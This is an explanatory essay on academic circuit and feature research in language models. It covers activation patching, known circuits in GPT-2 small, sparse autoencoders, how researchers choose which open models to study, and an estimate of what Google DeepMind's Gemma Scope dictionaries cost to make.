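# Academic circuit research and its dependence on small open models and released dictionaries

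## What circuit and feature research needs from a model

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. In a language model, researchers read the activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while processing a text, and alter some of them to see whether the output changes. The companies that run the most capable models sell access through an interface that only accepts and returns text, so researchers can't do either through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that studying mechanisms requires activations and the ability to intervene on them, and that commercial deployments often offer neither.

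Researchers outside those companies therefore work mostly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The usual ones are GPT-2 from OpenAI, Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI, Gemma from Google and Llama from Meta. Companies have also published dictionaries for a few models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. A dictionary is a large learned set of directions in a model's activations that may correspond to concepts. Most of these open models are small or old compared with frontier systems, the most capable AI systems of their time. How much that matters depends partly on what the methods need.

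### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are almost all transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI published in 2019, has 12 layers. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it:

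stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

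The architecture is convenient to study because, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the final vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components. A researcher can therefore isolate what one attention head contributed and replace it. A circuit is a set of such components, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

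The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and the University of California, Berkeley. It examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Researchers still use this task, known as indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists some of its advantages: the answer is a single token, so success is easy to score, and the experimenter can vary names, places and sentence patterns one at a time.

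The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name over 100,000 generated sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

To find the components behind that number, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which runs like this on the sentence about the store:

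1. Write a second prompt that changes one thing. If Mary gives the drink instead of John, the names and their order in the opening clause stay the same but the answer becomes "John".
2. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second prompt, but at one chosen place, say the output of a single attention head at the last token, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
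4. Measure the logit difference. If it moves from "John" towards "Mary", that head carries information that tells the two prompts apart.
5. Repeat for the other heads, positions and layers.

A sweep over every head at one position requires 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts, which takes little compute on a model of this size.

The direction of copying affects which components a patching experiment finds. Copying an activation from the original run into the altered one ("denoising") tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way ("noising") tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose a component C gives the right answer only if A and B are both intact. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, so a researcher who only denoises one component at a time will miss both. Noising finds them, since damage to either one breaks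 the result. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both, but noising A alone has no visible effect because B is still intact. The choice of second prompt also matters, because patching tests only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the roles of John and Mary traces where the model keeps the identity and position of the indirect object, while substituting new names in the same grammatical pattern traces where it keeps the names themselves.

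Wang and colleagues mainly used a finer version called path patching, which changes what one component passes to one other component and leaves its remaining connections alone. For their second prompts they took the same sentences with three unrelated names. They started at the logits and worked backwards, asking at each stage which heads fed the ones they had just found, and ended with 26 attention heads. Their account of what the heads do together is a three-step algorithm:

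1. Identify all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove the names that occur more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

"Duplicate token heads" detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Two other kinds of head detect the same thing by a longer route. "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) pass this information to the end of the sentence, mostly as the position of the repeated name and to a lesser extent as the name itself. This makes the three "name mover heads", in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero), attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team calculated from their weights what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

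To test the explanation, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the sentences with unrelated names, so that only the circuit's heads could respond to the names in a particular sentence. The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they disabled all the name mover heads in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been inactive began copying the name. These "backup name mover heads" are a natural case of B compensating for the loss of A. A harsher test disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and compared the two logit differences. They were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the full model's original 3.56, so the circuit leaves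 out something that contributes to the model's result.

The three-step algorithm should fail if the sentence "Mary was happy" is inserted before John hands over the drink, because both names then occur twice and the second step removes them both. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this and found that GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. The isolated circuit did better than the whole model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. They traced this to the test itself. Isolating the circuit cuts off every input to the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", which always points to the wrong name and so reveals the answer. When they searched for a circuit on the new sentences from scratch, they recovered all the original heads plus some extra connections.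 I think this shows that the heads are real and that the algorithm is a summary that holds for the original sentence pattern. Nainani and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could establish this because they could patch the same model as the original team. If only a model's owner could access its internals, other researchers could not correct a circuit claim about it in this way.

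### From neurons to dictionaries

Wang and colleagues treated whole attention heads as their units and did not intervene on the MLP layers in their main experiments, so their account leaves out what those layers contribute. In early trials, the model could still do the task after losing any one MLP layer except the first, but not after losing all the later ones. To explain what an MLP layer contributes, a researcher needs smaller units. The obvious candidates are its neurons, the individual numbers it computes between its input and output.

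Neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report the same problem with attention heads and consider whole layers too coarse. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions, so any one neuron takes part in representing many concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

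If concepts are directions, one can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector x from a few entries in a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves as follows:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, turns x into a list of strengths f, one for each dictionary entry. The function σ sets negative and, in some designs, small values to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results together to give x̂, an approximation of x. The list f is much longer than x, but nearly all of it is zero for any given token. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make this loss small:

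loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty grows with the number of active entries or with their total strength, depending on the design, and λ sets its weight. Lieberum and colleagues call the entries latents to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model may use.

A toy example shows the tradeoff between the two terms. The activation has only two numbers, x = (1.3, 1.6), and the dictionary has four latents with made-up labels. The encoder scores each latent by how far x points in its direction and sets any score below 1.7 to zero.

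| Latent | Direction | Score | Strength after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place names | (1, 0) | 1.30 | 0 |
| French text | (0, 1) | 1.60 | 0 |
| French cities | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Computer code | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.08 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8), about (1.24, 1.65), which misses x by a squared error of 0.0064. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 for each active latent, the loss is 0.1064. The same x can also be written exactly as 1.3 parts "place names" plus 1.6 parts "French text", but that takes two active latents and gives a loss of 0.2, so training favours "French cities". With λ = 0.005, the "French cities" loss is 0.0114 and the two-latent loss is 0.010, so training favours the two latents. The language model is the same in both cases, and the dictionary's concepts differ only because the person training it chose a different λ.

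Latents also come without labels. Researchers collect the texts on which a latent is most active and infer a name from them, often using another language model to read the texts. The name is a guess until someone tests it by intervening on the latent. Barez and colleagues recommend checking, among other things, whether the concept disappears from the model's responses when the latent is switched off, and whether it appears when only that latent is switched on. Both checks require a running copy of the model as well as the dictionary.

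An SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer describes that output but not how the layer produced it. A transcoder instead learns to predict the layer's output from its input. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder with few active latents, so it approximates the layer using parts that researchers can hope to interpret. Because each latent reads from the layer's input and contributes to its predicted output, researchers can trace its influence on latents in later layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of several later ones. Researchers use these tools to draw attribution graphs, which show which latents influenced which others, and the output, on a single prompt.

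### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted evaluation techniques by the access they require. Their concern was the outside auditor, but the academic is in much the same position. Adapted to circuit research, the levels look like this:

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text interface | Outputs for chosen inputs | Behavioural tests, comparison of prompts |
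| Token probabilities | How likely the model finds each next token | Measuring a logit difference |
| Open weights | The parameters, and so every activation and gradient | Patching, disabling components, training an SAE or transcoder, further training of the model |
| Full openness | Training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well | Tracing when a circuit forms and which texts contributed; retraining with one thing changed |

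*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the most powerful models as closed, running on their providers' hardware and accessible only through queries, which sometimes also return output probabilities. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so an outsider who receives the values for both "Mary" and "John" can repeat the behavioural half of the indirect object study on a closed model, including the version of the prompt in which Mary was happy. The outsider still cannot do the other half, which is finding the heads responsible for the behaviour.

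Even output probabilities are not always available through OpenAI's API. According to the reference page for *Create chat completion*, support for settings differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are not supported for reasoning models. Another user on the forum, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from both models after switching reasoning off. These users' reports may be out of date, but they suggest that a research programme cannot rely much on a setting that the provider is free to withdraw.

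Terms for access between output probabilities and full weights are inconsistent. Casper and colleagues rule out mechanistic interpretability under "grey-box" access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes inner activations in the term. A more useful distinction is whether researchers can only read activations or can also overwrite them. Reading is enough to train an SAE, which learns from stored activation vectors, but patching requires both reading and overwriting. In principle, researchers can do either without downloading the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run whatever procedures they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters.

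Access to a model's weights does not include access to its training history. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that even auditors who may inspect the weights and source code typically do not see the training data. This limits circuit research too. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 small result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Patching the finished model cannot settle this. Researchers would have to train a second model without dropout but otherwise the same, which requires the original data and code. Fully open models come with both, and with checkpoints saved during training, so anyone who can pay for the computing can run such experiments.

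### Two dependences

Academic work in this field depends on a model and, increasingly, on a dictionary. Every experiment described above requires a model whose activations the researcher can access, which for most academics means one whose developer has published the weights. Wang and colleagues needed only such a model, and no dictionary, to find the indirect object circuit.

Work on latents also requires an SAE or transcoder trained on the model being studied, at the location being studied, since a dictionary learned from one model's activations does not fit another's. Anyone with the weights may train their own, but Lieberum and colleagues write that the high cost of a comprehensive set has limited such research outside industry. Their release was meant to fill that gap. Conversely, OpenAI has trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, but outsiders have no activations to run them on because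 the model's weights are unpublished.

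## Which models academics study, and why those

Nobody seems to have published a count of which models circuit papers use or which ones people study with dictionaries. The available counts cover broader or related fields, and each measures something different.

### Counts of model use

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a count of which models academics study, though it covers the models' sizes and test scores, not their names. The team started from the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research and kept the 184 that ran experiments on the internals of open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40%. The gap in size has also widened.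 The median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024. The team runs a service that lets researchers experiment on large models remotely, so it had a reason to look for such a gap, but it describes its selection rules well enough for others to repeat the count.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax, published up to July 2025, and extracted 3,074 results. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results. BERT and its variants account for 58%, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) for 62%. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words, unlike models that write text one token at a time. The review attributes BERT's dominance to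 early availability, strong performance and suitability for many research questions. Most of the articles are not circuit research. The review classes 140 as mechanistic, on a broad definition, and found that only 19% of studies intervened on the model.

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about existing models, which a language model extracted from papers accepted at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Its analysis, based mostly on the 2025 papers, found a strong preference for the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. "GPT" here includes OpenAI's closed models, for which the catalogue has almost no findings from interventions. The selection of papers may also have affected the ranking, because *Modelpedia* covers only the 972 papers that scored highest on a keyword search, and papers gained points for naming certain models, such as "llama-3".

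It would be feasible to count the models studied in circuit and dictionary papers alone. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, few enough for one person to read. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, already has a table that labels each paper by component type and method, but not by model.

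### The main models

| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI, 2019 | 117 million | Runs on almost any computer |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | One training recipe at many sizes, with public checkpoints |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Meta, 2024 | 1 to 405 billion | Can do realistic tasks at 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | Google, 2024 and 2025 | Mostly 1 to 27 billion | Published dictionaries |
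| Qwen 2.5 and later | Alibaba, from 2024 | From 0.5 billion | Strong for its size |

Memory explains much of the preference for small models. A parameter stored at the usual 16-bit precision takes two bytes, so the weights of GPT-2 small take up about 0.23 gigabytes, those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama about 16, and those of the largest Gemma about 54. Activations and gradients need more memory. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in a word, used a single 48-gigabyte graphics card to study two sizes each of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, laboratories with high-end hardware can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. To study larger models, researchers have to split them across several machines and make their experimental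 code work with the split. A model of 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory.

GPT-2 small therefore takes far less compute to study than the other models. A student can patch every head on a laptop, look at the result and try another prompt within an hour. With a very large model, each attempt requires booking time on shared machines.

Pythia attracts researchers because EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes on the same texts in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each. If a circuit appears in the 410-million-parameter model and not in the 160-million one, a difference in training text can't be the reason. A comparison of GPT-2 with Llama can't rule that out, because the two differ in size, data, date and architecture. The checkpoints also let researchers see when a circuit forms. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), which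 uses both of these Pythia models, gives their training length as about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, which is 2.1 million tokens per step. Checkpoints come every 1,000 steps after a denser series at the start, so researchers can date a circuit's appearance to within about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the training run. The training text amounts to just under one pass through the Pile, a public collection, and Pythia is the only fully open model in the table.

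Llama, Gemma and Qwen are open-weight models without public training data. Researchers use them because they can do things that GPT-2 can't, such as answering science questions. Gemma also has Gemma Scope, a released set of dictionaries, so researchers don't have to train their own. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatically written labels for latents still fit when a text is translated or reworded. It uses the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the second version of Gemma Scope, with the stated aim of auditing the tools that practitioners actually use. This choice is sensible for an audit, and it also means that the popularity of a model and its dictionary led directly to another study of the same pair. The study repeated its main analyses on two smaller Gemma models and on Llama 3.1.

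Academics began studying Qwen later. In 2025 a benchmark paper discussed below still described it as little studied. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's release of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models, removes one reason to choose Gemma instead.

### How a model stays in use

Researchers still study GPT-2 small in 2026, even though a single card can run much better models, partly because they already know some of its circuits. Someone with a new method for finding circuits needs to test it on a case where the answer is known, because otherwise they can't tell a discovery from a mistake. Circuits that earlier researchers worked out by hand serve as the answers. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used four such circuits, including the indirect object circuit, to test the scores the field uses to judge circuits. Three of the four come from GPT-2 small. Each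 new study of this kind gives later researchers more results on GPT-2 small to compare with.

Software has a similar effect. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call the open-source library TransformerLens a key practical tool for such experiments. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda originally developed it because standard machine learning software is designed for training models and is awkward for taking a trained one apart. TransformerLens attaches "hooks" to the model, points where the researcher's own code can save, change, remove or replace an activation while the model processes text. With these hooks, researchers can do activation patching in a few lines of code.

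TransformerLens rebuilds each model in a common format, so somebody has to write a conversion for every new architecture. A researcher who picks an unsupported model has extra work before the first experiment, but an experiment written for one supported model will usually run on another with small changes. The letter-counting study ran all its experiments with TransformerLens. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) also used it, first to repeat an earlier study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and then to run the same experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The library therefore favours supported models in general more than GPT-2 in particular. NNsight, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, avoids the conversion by wrapping models in their original form.

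Courses and reviewers probably reinforce these habits, although there is little direct evidence. Teaching material in this field often asks students to reproduce famous results. Barez and colleagues, for instance, published code notebooks with their survey that reproduce key findings. A student who learns by reproducing a result will usually learn on the model it came from. Reviewers are likely to ask how a new method compares with older ones, and the comparison is easiest on the model where the older ones have published scores.

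A small poll suggests that convenience and popularity influence how people choose methods for explaining models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had selected a method. Ease of implementation or good documentation was a main reason for 52.9% and popularity for 47.1%, while 29.4% cited rigorous research support. The poll did not ask about choosing models, and the most common method was feature attribution, so the results apply to model choice in circuit research only by analogy.

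### The greater-than circuit

In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number greater than 41. They traced the behaviour largely to neurons in the MLP layers that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

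In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire wanted to test cross-layer transcoders, which researchers at Anthropic had recently introduced. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* explains that the company chose the greater-than task because its circuit was already well described and relies heavily on MLP layers, the part of the model that a transcoder imitates. The indirect object circuit relies mainly on attention heads, so it would have been a weaker test.

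Goodfire trained a transcoder for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 49,152 latents for each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. About 79 are active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%, which appears to be how often the model still predicts the same next token when the transcoder replaces its MLP layers. Goodfire considers this consistent with Anthropic's results.

The test then had three steps:

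1. Draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".
2. For each of the ten most probable continuations, take the 16 latents with the most influence on it, giving 160 before removing duplicates.
3. Run about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years, and calculate how much each latent adds to or subtracts from the logit of every possible end year.

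Step 3 repeats the analysis from 2023, adapted to a transcoder. A neuron adds one vector to the residual stream, but a cross-layer latent adds one at every layer from its own onwards, so Goodfire summed them:

contribution to year ZZ = a · (d₁ + d₂ + … ) · u_ZZ

Here, a is how active the latent is, the d's are the vectors it adds at successive layers, and u_ZZ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of ZZ. A latent that compares two years should have a boundary that moves with the starting year. With a starting year of 41, it should raise the logits of 42 through 99 and lower the rest, and with a starting year of 90, it should raise only those of 91 through 99.

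Goodfire found latents that resemble the neurons from 2023, but the most influential latents behave differently. The latent with the most influence on the answer "18" is in layer 8 and mainly raises years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it raises 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Other latents respond to only a few starting years, such as one that responds only to 6 through 14 and another that responds only to 11. One of the more influential latents favours small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires. The graph also contained latents with no obvious counterpart in the earlier study, including one that raises even numbers after an odd starting year. In ordinary text, this latent is active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons".

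The mismatch could have several causes, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Goodfire selected latents using one prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many, and a prompt about 1711 will tend to pick out latents that specialise in numbers near 11. The calculation in step 3 treats each latent in isolation and may miss how they act together. It was also designed for the original model's neurons, and Goodfire warns that it may not suit transcoders. The transcoder could also be dividing the computation into pieces that GPT-2 doesn't use.

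Even so, Goodfire could see the problem because of the older result. The texts that most activate the layer 8 latent contain series of dates, and the latent is active on the later dates. A researcher who had only those texts would have labelled it a greater-than latent. Goodfire knew from the earlier study what a greater-than unit's contributions should look like, and could see that this latent's contributions were different.

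The greater-than circuit was still in use in 2026. Geng and colleagues took the published version, which has 235 connections, and made up to 180 variants of the same size by swapping some connections for others. They then compared the variants in pairs to see whether the usual score ranks the one that does the task better on new prompts higher. The score measures how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit receives replacement values. When those values came from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs. When they were zeros, it scored higher in 53.4%, and the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate. Some of this difference comes from the design, since the team measured accuracy using replacement values from other prompts, which favors a score that uses them too. But an error rate of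 more than half is a good reason not to choose between circuits by a score based on zeros.

The 2023 study was about arithmetic in one small model. The two later studies used it to learn about transcoders and scoring, rather than about GPT-2 or dates in particular.

### A benchmark's choice of models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for locating circuits and concepts, and has public leaderboards to which anyone can submit results. The team chose Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small so that the models would vary in size, family, ability and prominence in the field. They included GPT-2 because so much earlier work had used it, and Qwen even though little earlier work had.

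They chose tasks in the same mixed way. Indirect object identification and two-digit arithmetic were already well studied. The other two were new or nearly so: simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from a set called ARC. A circuit can only explain a task that the model can do, so the team first measured how often each model gave the right answer:

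| Model | Indirect object | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-2 could score below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions because the models had to write their answers freely. The only benchmark task it can do is the indirect object task, for which it is best known. Researchers therefore can't use it to find a circuit for answering science questions. The indirect object task is also a poor measure of what a larger model adds, since the largest of the four models did worst on it and a model one-sixteenth its size did best.

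Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small, which is much smaller and less capable than the other models, may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from those of larger models trained on more data. They hadn't compared the mechanisms to check this. They also worry about reusing tasks, since methods can improve on a narrow set of examples without improving in general. As a partial safeguard, the private test set for the indirect object task uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

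The benchmark will probably keep all four models in use for some time, because researchers who want a method on the leaderboard have to run it on models from this list, including GPT-2 small. But the same rule also leads them to work on Qwen and on two tasks that hardly anyone had examined, so a benchmark can also move a field beyond the cases it usually studies.

### Arguments about concentration

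The main argument for studying a few models is that researchers can check and extend each other's work, as Nainani and colleagues did with the indirect object circuit. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, the 2025 repeat of the study on GPT-2 small and Pythia, is a more ordinary example. It reports that the original code was scattered over several branches and that many scripts needed major changes before they would run. Reusing the models caused no such trouble, since anyone can load the same weights. If every group studied a different model, a failed replication could mean either that the first result was wrong or that the second model works differently.

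The argument against concentrating on one model is that researchers can mistake its peculiarities for facts about language models in general. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a possible example. If they result from dropout, as Wang and colleagues suspected, they reflect one training choice made in 2019, and a model trained without dropout might have none. Yet someone who had studied only GPT-2 could reasonably conclude that transformers generally have backup heads. More studies of the same model wouldn't correct the mistake, because they would all find the same heads.

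Most of the findings in *Modelpedia* from the 2025 conference rest on one model and one dataset. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) similarly criticizes most mechanistic work as ad hoc interpretation fitted to a fixed task and a fixed model.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of research. Testing a transcoder or a scoring rule requires a circuit that people already understand, and GPT-2 small is a good place to find one. If a method can't recover a simple mechanism in a small model, there is little reason to trust it on a complicated one, whatever larger models are like. A success is weaker evidence about how the method will perform elsewhere. Similarly, a description of how GPT-2 compares two years can't be assumed to apply to other models until someone studies them.

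Researchers who generalise from one model to others rely on the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí call this the universality hypothesis and regard it as a fundamental premise of the field. If it were false, they argue, each network could have its own procedure for the same task, and researchers would have to start again with every model.

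## What released dictionaries contain and what they cost to make

Gemma is popular partly because of Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind published for Gemma 2 in 2024. Several later releases are based on its design. Lieberum and colleagues describe how they made Gemma Scope in enough detail for an outsider to estimate the cost.

### How Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope

The work had five steps:

1. **Run the model.** The team passed billions of tokens of text through Gemma 2 and recorded activations at three sites in each layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP.
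2. **Store the activations.** They shuffled the vectors in groups of about a million and wrote them to hard drives.
3. **Train an SAE for each site.** Each one saw between 4 and 16 billion tokens, with the widest dictionaries seeing the most.
4. **Vary the sparsity.** They trained further SAEs for the same site with different values of λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty.
5. **Measure and publish.** They scored the SAEs on how well they rebuild the activations and put the weights online.

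The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 26 layers and the 9-billion one has 42, which makes 204 sites at three per layer. Each site has dictionaries of two widths, one with 16,384 latents and the other with 65,536 (for the 2B model) or 131,072 (for the 9B). These 408 dictionaries account for the "more than 400" SAEs in the main release. Counting each sparsity level separately brings the total to over 2,000. The release also has SAEs for three layers of the 27B model and three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model, some dictionaries with about a million latents, and a set of transcoders for the 2B model.

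Step 4 is needed because nobody knows the right value of λ in advance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured some of the published SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. One with 16,384 latents, about 38 of them active at a time, left 22.6% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Another of the same width, with 76 active, left 18.6% unexplained, and a wider one with 118 active left 12.1%. Shorter lists of active latents are easier to read but leave out more of what the model computed, so Google DeepMind published several versions for users to choose from.

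The download is small. A 131,072-latent SAE for the 9B model is almost entirely two matrices, which together hold about 940 million numbers, or 3.8 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Lieberum and colleagues found that running it at 16 bits, which halves the size, makes a negligible difference. They didn't publish the activations or the text, which resembles the private training data of the first Gemma models. Gemma Scope is therefore like an open-weight model, in that outsiders can use the dictionaries but can't retrain them on the same data with one thing changed.

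### Storage

Gemma 2 9B represents each token with 3,584 numbers, and the team stored each number in 4 bytes. For the residual stream after one layer, 8 billion tokens take up

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes ≈ 104 tebibytes

A tebibyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% more than a terabyte, and a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes. The 9B model has 126 sites, so at the same size per site it needs about 12.8 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues give a total of about 17 pebibytes for the 2B and 9B models, and about 20 with the longer training runs and the 27B model included.

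The drives also have to be fast, because an SAE is a shallow network and gets through its data quickly. The team could process a batch of 4,096 vectors for a 131,072-latent SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Such a batch is 59 megabytes, so training one SAE at that speed requires about 1.3 gigabytes of data a second, and many SAEs were training at once. The team built servers that read the data for a site once and sent it to all the SAEs training there. Each training job also kept a record of the batches it had processed, so it could catch up after a crash.

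### Computing

Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020. They don't give this in hours or dollars, but it can be converted roughly into rented time on Nvidia's H100, a common processor for AI work:

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training of GPT-3 | 6 operations per parameter per token, 300 billion tokens | 3.15 × 10²³ operations |
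| Gemma Scope | 20% of that | 6.3 × 10²² operations |
| Speed of one H100 | 40% of its 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations a second | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| Time | Operations divided by speed | About 44,000 GPU-hours |
| Price | $2.50 an hour | About $110,000 |

The H100's faster 32-bit mode runs at half the 16-bit speed, which would double the time and bring the price to about $220,000. The figure could be higher, since the team's "over 20%" is a minimum. These estimates exclude salaries and storage.

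On the assumptions in the table, a single dictionary with 131,072 latents, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 9B, would cost around $210, or roughly one five-hundredth of the price of the suite. Going by the time per batch, training this SAE on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours on the eight TPUv3 chips, and would take about 32 hours on one H100. Producing the activations means running half the model on those tokens, which would take the H100 about another 52 hours.

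Many researchers spend much less, because they use smaller dictionaries or less text. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs for two small Qwen3 models with the default settings of sparsify, a free library from EleutherAI. The release *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* contains a single SAE with 16,384 latents for the output of one MLP layer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries for Qwen3-8B on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, the activations for one site take up 82 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, which fits on a laptop.

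### What a university could afford

A research group with a large grant could pay for the computing behind Gemma Scope. The work would take about a month on 64 rented H100s, but about seven and a half months on a single server with eight, even if nothing went wrong.

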